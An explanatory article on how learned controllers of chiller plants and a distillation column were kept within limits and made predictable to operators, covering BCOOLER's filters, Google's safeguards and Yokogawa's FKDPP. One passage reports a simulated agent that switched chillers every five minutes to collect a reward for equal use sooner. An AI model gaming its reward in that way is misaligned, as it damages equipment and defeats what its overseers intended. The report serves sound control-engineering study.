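# How Deployed Reinforcement-Learning Controllers of Cooling Systems and Chemical Plants Were Made Predictable to Operators

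## How plants are controlled and where a learned controller fits

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by trial and error. A numerical reward scores the outcome of each action, and training shifts the controller towards actions that score well. Most RL research on heating and cooling has been done only in simulation, but a few companies have connected learned controllers to working plants. Google did so to cool its data centres. Its AI laboratory DeepMind then worked with Trane, a provider of building management systems, on the cooling plants of a university campus and a commercial building. In Japan, the automation company Yokogawa used an RL controller on a distillation column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber.

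All of these plants already had automatic controls and operators who supervised them. The operators need to foresee roughly what a new controller will do so that they can judge whether an odd movement calls for a response. The developers have tried to help by limiting the controller's actions, smoothing its changes and taking steps to win operators' acceptance. The benefits of these measures, and the efficiency lost to them, depend a good deal on the plant.

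### A chiller plant

Large buildings often cool their air with chilled water. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *WaterSense at Work* (2023) divides the cycle into four stages. Pumps send water at 38 to 45°F (about 3 to 7°C) through heat exchangers, where it absorbs heat and warms by 10 to 20°F. The water then returns to the chiller, a refrigeration machine, and transfers that heat to a refrigerant, which turns to gas. A compressor drives the gas into a condenser, where it becomes liquid again and passes the heat to a separate loop of water, called condenser water. The condenser water enters at 80 to 85°F (27 to 29°C), leaves 10 to 20°F warmer, and goes to an outdoor cooling tower, where evaporation cools it before it returns to the condenser.

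The chiller works more efficiently when the two loops are closer in temperature, so a plant can save chiller power by making the chilled water warmer or the condenser water colder. But the building's cooling load limits how warm the chilled water can be, and the tower must do more work to make the condenser water colder. The tower also cannot cool water below the wet-bulb temperature, which is the temperature a wet surface reaches by evaporation and depends on the weather. According to the EPA guide, the best condenser-water temperature is 5 to 7°F above the wet-bulb temperature.

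Energy use also depends on how many chillers are running. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes BCOOLER, the RL controller that DeepMind and Google tested with Trane. In its plant data, two chillers used more energy than one at a building load of about 200 tons, and less than one at 800 tons (a ton is about 3.5 kW of cooling). In cold weather some plants can leave the compressors off, which engineers call free cooling. The settings that use the least energy therefore change with the weather, the load and how dirty the heat exchangers are.

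### A distillation column

A distillation column separates liquids that boil at different temperatures. The mixture flows into a tall vessel with a heater, called the reboiler, at the bottom. Vapour rises past liquid running down, and the component with the lower boiling point collects at the top. A condenser there turns the vapour back into liquid. Part of that liquid, called the reflux, flows back down the column, which improves the separation.

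Operators watch the liquid level because it measures how much material the column holds. If the level drifts, more is entering than leaving, or the reverse. The process-control consultant Myke King, in *Practical Process Control Part 10*, explains why heat is an awkward way to control the level. Extra heat makes bubbles in the reboiler, which push liquid into the column, so the level rises at first and falls only once more liquid has boiled off. A controller that responds to the early rise by adding more heat makes things worse. Heat also affects purity, since it can drive the heavier component up into the top product, and the extra reflux that corrects this then disturbs the bottom product. King describes a badly designed scheme in which reboiler heat and reflux each control a level. After an increase in feed, they push each other upwards until the plant reaches some limit, probably an automatic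 shutdown.

Operating cost is another reason to run a column close to its limits. Sigurd Skogestad (2006), in *The dos and don'ts of distillation column control*, defines this cost as the cost of the feed, minus the value of the products, plus the cost of energy. It is always lowest when the most valuable product is exactly at its purity limit, because a producer who sells methanol purer than the specification, for example, gives the buyer extra methanol for free. Skogestad calls any distance that the operator keeps from such a limit "back-off". Back-off always raises the operating cost, though the increase may be very small, but it makes the column easier to control.

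The Japanese column is at the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials, which belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022. It separates butadiene from substances with similar boiling points, using as much waste heat as possible and steam for the rest. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a customer story with staff interviews, swings in the level can harm the product, excess steam wastes money, and changes in the weather upset the balance. Operators managed this by hand, adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes, as a manager at ENEOS Materials recalled in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

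### The layers of control

Such plants have layers of control, with the fastest at the bottom. The bottom layer consists of PID (proportional-integral-derivative) loops. Each loop compares a measurement with a target value, called the setpoint, and adjusts a device such as a valve based on the current gap, the gap accumulated over time and how fast the gap is changing. Above the PID loops, a chemical plant may have advanced process control (APC), which uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond and adjusts the loops' setpoints accordingly. Yokogawa (2022) describes weaknesses in both: PID copes poorly with several disturbances at once, and APC with rapid vaporisation or large changes in the raw material. Yokogawa sells the alternative, so it has reason to stress these weaknesses, but the Yokkaichi staff also report that they had tried and failed to automate their two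 valves by conventional means.

Operators of a chemical plant monitor and adjust all this through a computer system called a distributed control system (DCS). The equivalent in a building is the building management system. It normally follows a sequence of operations (SOO), a set of hand-written rules that determine which machines run and at what setpoints. Each chiller also has its own controller, which adjusts the chiller to keep the water at the temperature setpoint it receives.

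Operators oversee the automatic layers. In chemical plants, experienced operators suspend automatic control and set values themselves when, for example, sudden rain cools the equipment. Interlocks, emergency shutdown systems and fire protection systems are separate from all these layers. An interlock is an independent safety function that blocks or stops an operation when specified conditions are not met. It responds to the state of the plant, regardless of who or what caused that state.

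BCOOLER worked near the top of this structure. At one of the two Trane sites, it chose values for twelve quantities every five minutes, including temperature setpoints for three chillers (40 to 52°F), a setpoint for the cooling towers (40 to 100°F), the flow of condenser water, and how many chillers, towers and pumps should run. The existing controllers then brought the plant to those values, and the building management system could check and alter an action before it reached the equipment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), an outside review, also stresses that BCOOLER left those controllers in place.

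FKDPP (Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming), the algorithm that Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, works at a lower level. It moves the valves directly through the DCS, so its manipulated variables (the quantities a controller changes directly) are the valve openings. No PID loop softens a bad choice before it reaches the valve. A bad setpoint from BCOOLER would reach the plant more gradually, through a loop whose behaviour the operators already know. BCOOLER's on/off choices don't have this protection, because a chiller either runs or does not.

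### State, action, reward and policy

A cooling decision by BCOOLER illustrates the basic terms of RL. The state is what the controller can observe, which for BCOOLER was 50 sensor values, such as temperatures, flow rates and which machines were on. The action is the set of values the controller sends to the plant. The reward is a number that scores the result, which for BCOOLER was the negative of the energy the chiller plant used in the next five minutes. The policy is the rule that maps the state to an action. An SOO is also a policy, but engineers write it instead of training it.

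Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant draws 300 kW. It uses 25 kWh in five minutes, so the reward is −25. Lowering the condenser-water setpoint would make the tower fans draw 12 kW more at once, but the chillers would benefit only when the colder water arrived. The plant would use 26 kWh in the first five minutes. The chillers would then draw 24 kW less, and the plant would use 24 kWh in each later five-minute period. Over fifteen minutes the rewards would add up to −74, against −75 if the setpoint were left alone. A controller that maximized reward over only the next five minutes would therefore reject the change, while one that maximized it over fifteen minutes would make it.

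For this reason RL maximises a sum of rewards over time, called the return: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. In the example, the colder water gives the lower return if γ = 0 and the higher return if γ = 1. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, usually within constraints. Luo and colleagues use two kinds of constraint. An action limit bounds what the controller may choose (x ≤ a ≤ y, for an action a), and the controller can always respect it because it picks a. An observation constraint bounds a measured outcome, such as keeping the supply-water temperature at or below 45°F over the coming minutes. The controller can only predict whether this constraint will hold, since the weather and the occupants also affect the outcome.

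Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator, so BCOOLER learned from the plant's own records and from the days it controlled the plant. FKDPP learned on a simulated plant before it controlled a real one. The reward used in that training drew closely on knowledge of process control, according to FKDPP's co-developer Takamitsu Matsubara in Yokogawa (2023).

### Why an optimiser may do what no operator would

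Operators have unwritten habits, such as changing one thing at a time or staying well clear of a limit. An optimiser behaves this way only if someone builds these habits into the reward or the constraints. If the reward measures only energy, the optimiser will choose a large, abrupt change over a gradual one that saves slightly less. If the best operating point lies at a limit, as Skogestad found for the purity of a column's main product, the optimiser will tend to remove the margin that operators had kept for comfort. It can also combine changes in one step that an operator would make in turn.

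Some of the resulting actions look odd but are right. The SOO at one Trane site held the condenser-water setpoint constant, while BCOOLER chose lower values on average, which used more power in the towers and less in the chillers. That is easy to follow once explained, but another case is harder. The water supplied to the building had an upper limit of 45°F, and the sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor used to check that limit. BCOOLER set the chiller to 47°F, so the supply water came out at 45°F, just within the limit.

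An operator who saw only the setpoint of 47°F would have had good reason to suspect a fault. The operator could not tell from the setpoint alone whether the controller had found a real saving or learned something false from bad data, and both happen in plants with drifting sensors. BCOOLER's actions were also hard to predict because its developers retrained it every day, so the same weather could lead to a different action a week later. They also had it occasionally try uncertain but promising actions to learn from them.

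### Four questions an operator can ask

A controller is predictable in a useful sense if the operator can say how far and how fast it can move, why it moves, and what happens when it stops. Requiring the operator to name its next action in advance would be too strict, since a controller that met that standard would add little to the operator's own judgement.

Action limits determine how far a controller can move a setpoint or valve. An operator who knows that a chiller's setpoint will stay between 40 and 52°F can rely on that without understanding the neural network behind it. The resulting water temperature is subject to observation constraints, which no one can guarantee will be met. Similarly, limiting a valve's movement doesn't guarantee the level, because a modest movement may have a large effect on it half an hour later.

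How fast a controller's behavior can change depends partly on action limits, when they cap the change in a single step, and partly on smoothing. Smoothing can make successive actions differ less, so that a valve moves gradually instead of jumping. It can also make successive versions of a policy differ less, so that a retrained controller still behaves much like the one operators know. A controller may have either kind of smoothing without the other.

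The measures for winning acceptance address the operators' question of why the controller acts as it does. At Yokkaichi, engineers compared the learned policy with past operating data and asked veteran operators whether its instructions satisfied them. In a human-in-the-loop trial that followed, the controller recommended valve settings and operators decided whether to enter them. These measures let operators see the controller's moves and their results, which may be more useful to someone on shift than a formal explanation, though they don't show how the algorithm chooses its moves.

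*What happens when it stops* covers who can switch the controller off, what switches it off automatically, and what takes over. The SOO took over from BCOOLER, and ordinary DCS operation takes over from FKDPP. A handover that abruptly changes several setpoints at once is itself a disturbance. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) lists a smooth transfer among the eight safety mechanisms of Google's system.

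Predictability in this sense is separate from safety, which the interlocks must secure even when a controller misbehaves. It is also separate from efficiency and can reduce it, because a narrow limit excludes good actions along with bad ones. Gamble and Gao acknowledge that they gave up some of the possible energy reduction when they confined Google's controller to a narrower operating range for the sake of reliability.

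### The deployments, and who described them

Google's system at first used neural networks to recommend actions for the cooling equipment (Evans and Gao, 2016, *DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%*). By 2018 it sent its actions directly to the plant, under operators' supervision (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*). Google's copy of the 2018 account lists one author as a Google employee and two as DeepMind's. The main sources for the column at Yokkaichi are joint press releases and a conference talk. In the table, closed-loop control means that the controller's actions go to the equipment without a person entering them.

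| Deployment | What the controller set | Mode | Who wrote the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres, 2016 | Operation of the cooling plant | Recommendations that operators carried out | Evans and Gao, of DeepMind and Google |
| Google data centres, 2018 | Operation of the cooling plant, every five minutes | Closed loop, with operators supervising | Gamble and Gao; Gasparik and colleagues, of Google and DeepMind |
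| University campus with Trane, paper of 2022 | Setpoints and on/off states of a chiller plant serving several buildings | Closed loop, on alternate days with the SOO for three months | Luo and colleagues, of DeepMind, Google and Trane |
| Mixed-use commercial building with Trane, paper of 2022 | Setpoints and on/off states of the chiller plant | Closed loop, on alternate days with the SOO for three months | Luo and colleagues, of DeepMind, Google and Trane |
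| Yokkaichi column, January to February 2022 | Two valves | Closed loop for 35 days, after a human-in-the-loop trial | Yokogawa with JSR, the plant's owner |
| Yokkaichi column, from April 2022, with formal adoption in March 2023 | Two valves | Closed loop | Yokogawa with ENEOS Materials |
| Yokkaichi column, routine use up to 2026 | Two valves | Closed loop, with operators able to stop it | Control Global, with Yokogawa's sponsorship, from a talk by an ENEOS Materials manager at Yokogawa's user conference |

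Every account in the table comes from a developer, a customer or a publication that the developer paid, so no outsider has reported from inside any of these control rooms. The accounts may still be accurate, and the BCOOLER paper in particular openly describes what went wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* is independent of the companies, but its account of BCOOLER relies on the developers' own paper.

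The survey also does not count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed RL, pending a public primary source showing that the controller was more than predictive control, which uses a model to forecast the results of candidate actions and picks the best. This caution is understandable because neither Google post uses the term "reinforcement learning". However, Luo and colleagues, some of whom work for Google, write that BCOOLER's core RL algorithm resembles the one in the data centres. The distinction is small in any case, because BCOOLER also forecasts the results of many candidate actions and picks among them, and it makes no difference to an operator's four questions.

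*Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu and colleagues, 2018) describes another Google RL controller that is easy to confuse with this one. That controller regulated temperature and airflow on a server floor, inside the building that the cooling plant serves. The table leaves it out.

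## Limits built into DeepMind's cooling controller

Every five minutes, BCOOLER lists a large number of possible actions, uses neural networks to predict the result of each, discards those that seem likely to break a limit and picks from the rest. Luo and colleagues chose this design over a network that outputs actions directly, partly because such a network would have needed careful tuning to satisfy every constraint at once. The networks predict only the temperature, which BCOOLER then compares with the bound, so an engineer could move the bound from 45 to 44°F without retraining anything.

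The developers never tested BCOOLER with one limit removed. Comparing versions would have meant running each one through enough different weather and building loads, and the trials lasted only three months. The developers could therefore describe how each limit works, but not how much it reduced the energy savings or how many problems it prevented.

### One decision, from sensors to setpoints

BCOOLER has about a minute to make each decision, starting from fresh sensor readings. It first builds a list of candidate actions. Each action consists of seven settings that can vary continuously, such as a water temperature, and five counts of machines. Four possible values for each of the seven settings would give 4⁷ = 16,384 combinations. Multiplying these by the 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 432 combinations of machine counts gives about seven million actions, which is consistent with the developers' rough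 figure of ten million.

Predicting the results of so many actions would take too long. BCOOLER therefore applies the action limits while it builds the list, one quantity at a time, so it never combines a forbidden value for one chiller with values for the other eleven quantities. This typically leaves about 100,000 actions. If more than 100,000 remain, BCOOLER keeps each of the N actions with probability 100,000/N.

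Ten neural networks then predict the result of every action on the list. Each network takes in the 50 sensor values and the action's 12 values, and outputs 25 predictions. One is the plant's average power use over the next fifteen minutes. The other 24 are for the observation constraints, and each is the highest or lowest value a particular sensor will reach in that time. For an upper limit on supply-water temperature, the networks predict the highest temperature, because a brief peak breaks the limit even when the average stays below it.

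The developers gave all ten networks the same structure, but different random starting weights and the training data in different orders. The predictions therefore differ a little, and they should differ more for actions unlike those in the data. BCOOLER takes the mean of the ten predictions, μ, as its estimate and their standard deviation, σ, as its measure of uncertainty. An action stays on the list only if, for every observation constraint with an upper bound u,

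μ + ασ ≤ u

where α is a constant that the developers set to 1. Predictions must stay clear of a lower bound by the same kind of margin.

In 95% of decisions BCOOLER then picks the remaining action with the highest score

−μ_E − ασ_E

where μ_E and σ_E are the mean and standard deviation of the predicted energy use. In other words, it looks for the lowest predicted energy use after adding a penalty for uncertainty. In the other 5% it explores: it changes the score to −μ_E + ασ_E, which favours uncertain actions, and draws one at random with better odds for higher scores. If the filter leaves no action at all, control returns to the SOO.

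### Limits on actions and limits on outcomes

Luo and colleagues list the permitted values for one of the two sites. In the table, gpm means US gallons per minute, and psid means a pressure difference in pounds per square inch.

| Quantity | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Temperature setpoint of each of three chillers (three quantities) | 40 to 52°F |
| Cooling-tower temperature setpoint | 40 to 100°F |
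| Condenser-water pump flow | 700 to 5,400 gpm |
| Chilled-water differential pressure | 12.5 to 20 psid |
| Chilled-water temperature in free cooling | 42 to 52°F |
| Number of chillers running their compressors | 0 to 3 |
| Number of chillers in free cooling | 0 to 3 |
| Number of cooling towers | 1 to 3 |
| Number of condenser-water pumps | 1 to 3 |
| Number of chilled-water pumps | 1 to 3 |

Some of these ranges are too wide to help an operator predict much. The condenser-water flow can vary nearly eightfold. The tower setpoint can be anywhere between 40 and 100°F, though in most weather the wet-bulb temperature would keep the tower from reaching the lower end. An operator would also see some values change without any effect, because BCOOLER always chooses all twelve and the plant uses only those that apply to its current mode. For example, changing the free-cooling setpoint does nothing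 while the compressors are running.

The twelve ranges account for 24 of the 59 constraints on actions, if each end of a range counts as one constraint. Luo and colleagues do not list the rest, but some depended on values the facility manager had picked, and they interacted in ways nobody had foreseen. At times they were so tight that no action satisfied them all.

BCOOLER never requests a value that violates these constraints, because the list it chooses from excludes forbidden values. However, a chiller may still fail to reach the setpoint it is given.

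The 24 observation constraints apply to outcomes, which BCOOLER can only predict. The developers considered the two usual ways of handling such constraints. One subtracts a penalty from the reward for each violation, but someone has to decide how many kilowatt-hours a degree above the limit is worth, and the developers found it very hard to get such figures from anyone. The other forbids all violations, but no controller can guarantee that future outcomes will stay within the limits. The developers settled for a filter that satisfies the constraints if the predictions are correct, accepted a small amount of violation, and adjusted the constraints by hand when necessary.

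Even the bound itself can move. Luo and colleagues give one example of a constraint on a temperature t₁:

t₁ ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁)/(h₂ − l₂) × (o₁ − l₂))))

They explain only that the symbols on the right are a mixture of measurements and values that the facility manager chose, which may change over time. If o₁ is a measurement and the others are fixed, the inner part is a sloping line with a ceiling at l₁ and a floor at h₁. With the invented values l₁ = 48, h₁ = 42, l₂ = 50, h₂ = 80 and h₃ = 50, the line gives 48 when o₁ is 50. Adding 3 gives 51, and the cap h₃ reduces the bound to 50. When o₁ is 65 the bound is 48, and when o₁ is 80 it is 45. Outdoor temperature would suit o₁, since a building generally needs colder water on hotter days. Operators are used to rules of this type, but someone who remembers a single figure for the limit will misjudge how close the plant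 is to it.

### A margin that grows with uncertainty

The filter treats two actions with the same predicted temperature differently if the networks disagree more about one of them. In an invented example, the supply water must stay at or below 45°F, and α is 1.

| | Action A | Action B | Action C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted peak temperature (μ) | 44.6°F | 44.6°F | 44.0°F |
| Standard deviation (σ) | 0.2°F | 0.6°F | 0.3°F |
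| μ + σ | 44.8°F | 45.2°F | 44.3°F |
| Result of the filter | Kept | Dropped | Kept |
| Predicted average power (μ_E) | 300 kW | 285 kW | 298 kW |
| Standard deviation (σ_E) | 4 kW | 4 kW | 10 kW |
| Score in normal operation | −304 | none | −308 |

In normal operation BCOOLER would choose A, although it predicts that B would use 15 kW less and C 2 kW less. If B would in fact have kept the water below 45°F, excluding it gives up that 15 kW saving. When BCOOLER explores, the score becomes −296 for A and −288 for C, so it is more likely to choose C. The filter still excludes B, because it runs before BCOOLER decides whether to explore.

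The margin makes the plant safer but slightly harder for operators to predict. An operator might see the supply water at 44.8°F one day and 44.3°F another, in similar weather, because the networks' predictions differed more from one another on the second day.

The protection given by a margin of one standard deviation depends on what σ measures. If actual temperatures were normally distributed around the prediction with standard deviation σ, an action that only just passed the filter would break the limit about 16% of the time. Setting α = 2 would reduce this to about 2%, but the filter would reject more good actions. The same α sets the penalty in the energy score, so making the filter stricter would also change how BCOOLER ranks the actions that pass.

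σ measures only how much the ten networks' predictions differ. All ten learned from the same records and have the same structure, so they can all be wrong in the same way. Luo and colleagues describe temperature sensors whose readings drifted, then jumped when someone recalibrated them. After such a jump, all ten predictions could be off by a similar amount while σ stayed small. The optimiser makes this worse because warmer supply water usually saves energy, so the actions that use the least energy tend to lie close to the limit, where a small error matters most.

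Early on, the networks had a more serious fault. They learned to predict from the sensor readings and ignore the action, because the SOO had kept many settings constant and the records showed little about the effect of changing them. A filter that uses such predictions cannot distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones. To fix this, the developers reduced the inputs from 176 available measurements to 50, gave groups of predictions their own inputs, and trained only on data from BCOOLER's own control, although they had about ten times as much from the SOO.

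### How far a setting can move in five minutes

BCOOLER changes each continuous setting, such as a chiller's setpoint, by multiples of a fixed step. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the limited precision of the equipment. BCOOLER also limits the size of each change, which does more for predictability than the fixed steps because it caps how far a setting can move before the next decision.

The paper on BCOOLER does not give the largest change the controller could make to a setpoint in one decision, so a reader can't judge how gradual its movements were. With a hypothetical cap of 4°F, a chiller's setpoint would need three decisions to cross its whole range from 40 to 52°F, and an operator would have at least ten minutes between the first movement and the last. With no cap, it could cross the range in one decision. The people who ran the two sites could presumably look the values up, since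 the developers worked out the constraints with Trane and the facility managers.

BCOOLER samples candidates between the smallest and largest step from a log-uniform distribution, because its developers wanted many candidates for fine adjustment and a few for coarse adjustment. Each doubling of the step size gets the same share of candidates. If the smallest step is 0.5°F and the largest 4°F (again invented), a third of the candidates lie 0.5 to 1°F from the last setpoint, a third 1 to 2°F, and a third 2 to 4°F. Uniform sampling would put only a seventh in the first range and four sevenths in the last.

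BCOOLER samples candidate actions more densely near the last action. This makes small moves more likely only because more of the candidates are small moves, so the best candidate is more likely to be one of them. The score itself includes no penalty for change. Suppose the setpoint is 44°F and two candidates remain, one at 44.5°F with a score of −301 and one at 48°F with a score of −300. BCOOLER picks 48°F, for a gain of 1 kW. With a penalty of 1 kW per degree of movement, the totals would be −301.5 and −304, and it would pick 44.5°F.

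The penalty for uncertainty restrains BCOOLER by favouring actions similar to those in the training data, which researchers call behaviour regularisation. But an action similar to one taken last week can still be far from the current setting.

Because BCOOLER samples its candidate actions at random, it could also choose different actions in two identical situations, even when it isn't exploring. The differences are probably small, but operators can't predict the exact setpoint from the sensor readings.

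### Written rules for the number of chillers

Starting or stopping a chiller is the most visible change BCOOLER can cause, and limiting the step size cannot make it gradual. One constraint therefore kept the chillers from turning on and off more than once every two hours. Before stopping a chiller, the controller had to predict whether the remaining ones could cool the building for the next two hours, or 24 decisions. For the other settings, it needed to predict only five to fifteen minutes ahead.

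The developers split the controller in two for this reason. Written rules set the number of chillers, and the learned part took that number as given and chose the remaining settings. The developers based the rules on expert knowledge of what was safe and on the plant's past data. They also left out the order in which the chillers took turns, because it changes only every few weeks.

Wong, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, show what can happen without such a split. Five of the six authors also worked on BCOOLER. In a simulated plant with two chillers, they rewarded a learned controller for saving power, keeping the building within its temperature limits, running exactly one chiller and using the two equally. A single agent using a standard algorithm, DMPO, turned the chillers on and off every five minutes because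 rapid switching at the start of the day collected the reward for equal use sooner. Its total reward was slightly higher than that of the better-behaved controller, although this switching would damage real chillers.

Penalising frequent switching in the reward kept the agents from learning anything useful. The switching problem was solved by dividing control between two agents, one that chose which chillers to run and how long to keep that selection, from five minutes to four hours, and another that adjusted the temperature setpoints. The pair ran each chiller for a few hours at a time and used 10% less energy than the single agent. It also used 17% less than a rule-based controller, but that controller was easy to beat because it kept its temperature setpoint fixed at 41°F.

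The experiment supports making decisions about chillers separately and less often. It gives little evidence on whether written rules or a second learned agent should make them, because Wong and colleagues used a learned agent and BCOOLER used rules. Operators can read written rules, but the rules limit the controller to patterns their writers thought of. Luo and colleagues do not publish BCOOLER's rules. They also describe no two-hour limit for pumps and cooling towers, although the learned part of the controller chose how many of these to run. Some of the constraints they do not list may have covered this equipment.

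### A forecast that stops after fifteen minutes

RL controllers often discount future energy use by setting the discount factor γ below 1. With five-minute steps and γ = 0.99, energy use an hour ahead counts for 89% of its value and energy use a day ahead for about 6%, and the weight never reaches zero. Luo and colleagues set γ to 1 and summed energy use over only the next fifteen minutes, partly because facility managers found a fixed horizon easier to understand than discounting. A manager can grasp "the lowest average power over the next fifteen minutes" and compare it with the meter reading.

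The developers also had technical reasons for using a fixed window. Many RL methods estimate long-term value at each step from the estimate at the next step, which suits sums of rewards but is awkward for the highest or lowest temperature in a period. With a fixed window, the developers could take the correct value directly from the plant's records and train the networks to predict it.

BCOOLER ignores effects that come after its fifteen-minute window, such as a saving from colder condenser water that takes twenty minutes to reach the chillers. Within that window, its forecast also assumes that control will continue much as it did in the records the networks learned from. The written rules covered the one decision for which fifteen minutes was clearly too short.

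### The filter in Google's data centres

According to Gamble and Gao, Google's 2018 system also calculated its confidence in each of billions of potential actions and eliminated those with low confidence. Taken literally, this rule is stricter than BCOOLER's filter, which keeps a very uncertain action if its predicted temperature is far enough below the limit. But their account, a short post for general readers, gives no threshold or formula.

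A DeepMind patent, *Optimizing data center controls using neural networks* (Evans, Gao and colleagues, 2020), is more specific. One group of models predicts properties such as temperature and pressure over the next hour, and the system removes any combination of settings predicted to break a limit. A second group predicts power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a building's total energy use to that of its computers. The system adds a constant times the standard deviation of these predictions to their mean to make a reliable choice, and subtracts that amount to explore. BCOOLER's scoring rule is essentially the same.

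In the patent, unlike in BCOOLER, the models can learn from different samples of the data or have different structures, so they are less likely to all make the same mistake. They also predict further ahead than BCOOLER's, from thirty minutes to as much as a day. That may be easier in a data centre, where Luo and colleagues say the demand for cooling is relatively stable. The patent doesn't prove that Google ran every part of this system, because a patent describes what a system may do. DeepMind also filed it in January 2017, more than a year before Gamble and Gao described direct control.

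The same caution applies to *Integrating machine learning into control systems for industrial facilities* (Gao, Gamble and colleagues, 2022), a Google patent application that dates from 2017. It describes a second set of limits in the plant's own control system, which matches the two layers of checks that Gamble and Gao report. The plant-side controller compares each recommended setting with a permitted range. For example, if at most ten cooling towers may run, it rejects a recommendation that would start an eleventh. It can also check how fast a setting is changing and how much recent recommendations vary. If they vary too much, it treats the predictions as unstable, holds the last good settings and switches to the ordinary rules.

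A check over several decisions can catch behaviour that a limit on each step would miss. A setpoint that alternates between 44 and 46°F every five minutes stays within a cap of 4°F per step, yet it would wear out equipment and worry operators. The threshold for such a check is hard to choose. The settings 44, 46, 44 and 46 have a variance of 1, while a steady rise through 42, 44, 46 and 48 has a variance of 5. A variance limit tight enough to stop the oscillation would also stop the steady rise, which may be the right response to a hot afternoon.

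### Exploration and daily retraining

Exploration makes BCOOLER less predictable by design. BCOOLER makes 288 decisions a day, one every five minutes, and 5% of them, or about 14, are exploratory. An operator on an eight-hour shift would see about five on average, at irregular times. Each has passed the action limits and the filter, so exploration does not extend how far a setting can move. But these movements lack the usual reason, since BCOOLER may pick an action because its result is uncertain and then reverse it five minutes later.

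How odd these actions look depends on a constant, β, which controls how strongly the random draw favours high scores. Luo and colleagues set β to 0.01 and multiply the score by it in their formula. An action that scores 10 points higher would then have only about 10% better odds of being chosen, and exploration would be close to a random pick from all the surviving actions. But they also call β a temperature, which normally divides the score. Dividing by 0.01 would make the draw nearly always land on one of the best-scoring actions. This second reading better fits their description of exploration as trying actions that look promising, but the published formula is not enough to confirm it.

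The developers accepted this drawback because BCOOLER had no simulator in which to experiment. If it had always chosen the settings it predicted would work best, its data would have become as uniform as the SOO's, and the networks would again have struggled to learn what each setting does.

Daily retraining changes the policy less visibly, shifting the predictions overnight but leaving the limits unchanged. These shifts should shrink as data accumulates. The latest day supplies a tenth of BCOOLER's own records after ten days of control, but only about 2% after 45 days, roughly what three months of alternate days would give. Older patterns therefore carry more and more weight, unless a cleaned heat exchanger or a recalibrated sensor changes the plant itself. This steadiness is a by-product of the growing records, since the training that Luo and colleagues describe has no penalty for departing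 from the previous version of the policy.

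## How Yokogawa's algorithm restrains change, and what bounds its valves

Unlike BCOOLER's training, FKDPP's training penalizes each new version of the policy for departing from the previous one. This makes learning steadier, but it does not by itself make a valve move gently, and the penalty no longer applies once training ends. At Yokkaichi, the valves' movements depend on the reward the engineers chose and on fixed limits around the controller. The main published accounts do not give figures for either.

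The algorithm is named after its parts. The penalty comes from dynamic policy programming (DPP). The algorithm uses the kernel to estimate an action's value in a new situation from similar situations in the training data. "Factorial" means the algorithm chooses a move for each valve separately.

### The charge for changing the policy

Azar, Gómez and Kappen (2010), in *Dynamic Policy Programming*, start from the usual aim of RL, the highest expected return, and subtract a charge when the new policy differs from a baseline policy. They measure the difference with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

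KL = Σ π_new(a) × log(π_new(a) / π_old(a))

Here π_old(a) and π_new(a) are the probabilities that the old and new policies choose action a in a given state, and the sum runs over all actions. KL is zero when the two policies are the same, and it grows when the new policy gives a high probability to an action that the old one rarely chose. The penalty is KL divided by a positive constant η, so a smaller η penalizes change more heavily. After each update, the new policy becomes the baseline for the next.

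The best policy under this rule has a simple form:

π_new(a) = π_old(a) × exp(η × A(a)) / Z

A(a) is the advantage of action a, meaning how much more return it should bring than the old policy's average. Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Azar and colleagues use the full expected return instead of the advantage, which gives the same result because the difference between the two is the same for every action and cancels out.

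Suppose a controller can close a valve a little, hold it or open it a little, and η is 1. The figures are invented.

| | Close | Hold | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Advantage | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| exp(advantage) | 0.37 | 1.00 | 2.72 |
| Old probability × exp(advantage) | 0.037 | 0.800 | 0.272 |
| New probability, after dividing by Z = 1.109 | 0.03 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
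| Greedy update, for comparison | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A greedy update always picks the action with the highest estimate, so it would go from opening the valve 10% of the time to opening it every time. This gains an advantage of 1 but incurs a penalty of log(1/0.1) = 2.30, for a score of −1.30. Leaving the policy unchanged scores 0. The penalised update gains 0.21 with a penalty of 0.11, and its score of 0.10 is the highest that any set of probabilities can reach.

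If the advantages stayed the same, the probability of opening would rise to 0.48 after two updates, 0.71 after three and 0.95 after five. Whether the restraint is significant depends on η, since with η = 5 a single update would raise the probability to 0.95.

The restraint is most useful when an estimate is wrong. Suppose noise produced the advantages in the table, and the next round gives the opposite values, +1 for closing and −1 for opening. The greedy policy would swing from always opening to always closing. The penalised policy would return to its original probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, because the factors exp(1) and exp(−1) cancel.

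In its final form, DPP stores a preference Ψ for each action a in each state x and updates it as follows:

Ψ_new(x, a) = Ψ(x, a) + r(x, a) + γ × E[M(x′)] − M(x)

M(x) is the average of the preferences in state x, weighted by the policy's probabilities, and E[M(x′)] is the expected value of that average in the next state. The policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(ηΨ). A preference is a running total, so one bad round adds only one bad entry to it.

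Azar and colleagues prove a general version of this. In the older methods they compare, the bound on lost performance depends on the largest error in any round of training. In DPP it depends on the average of the accumulated errors, which shrinks if the errors are random but not if every round repeats the same error. A simulator that always overstates how quickly steam changes a column's level would therefore still lead to errors in DPP, as it would in a greedy method.

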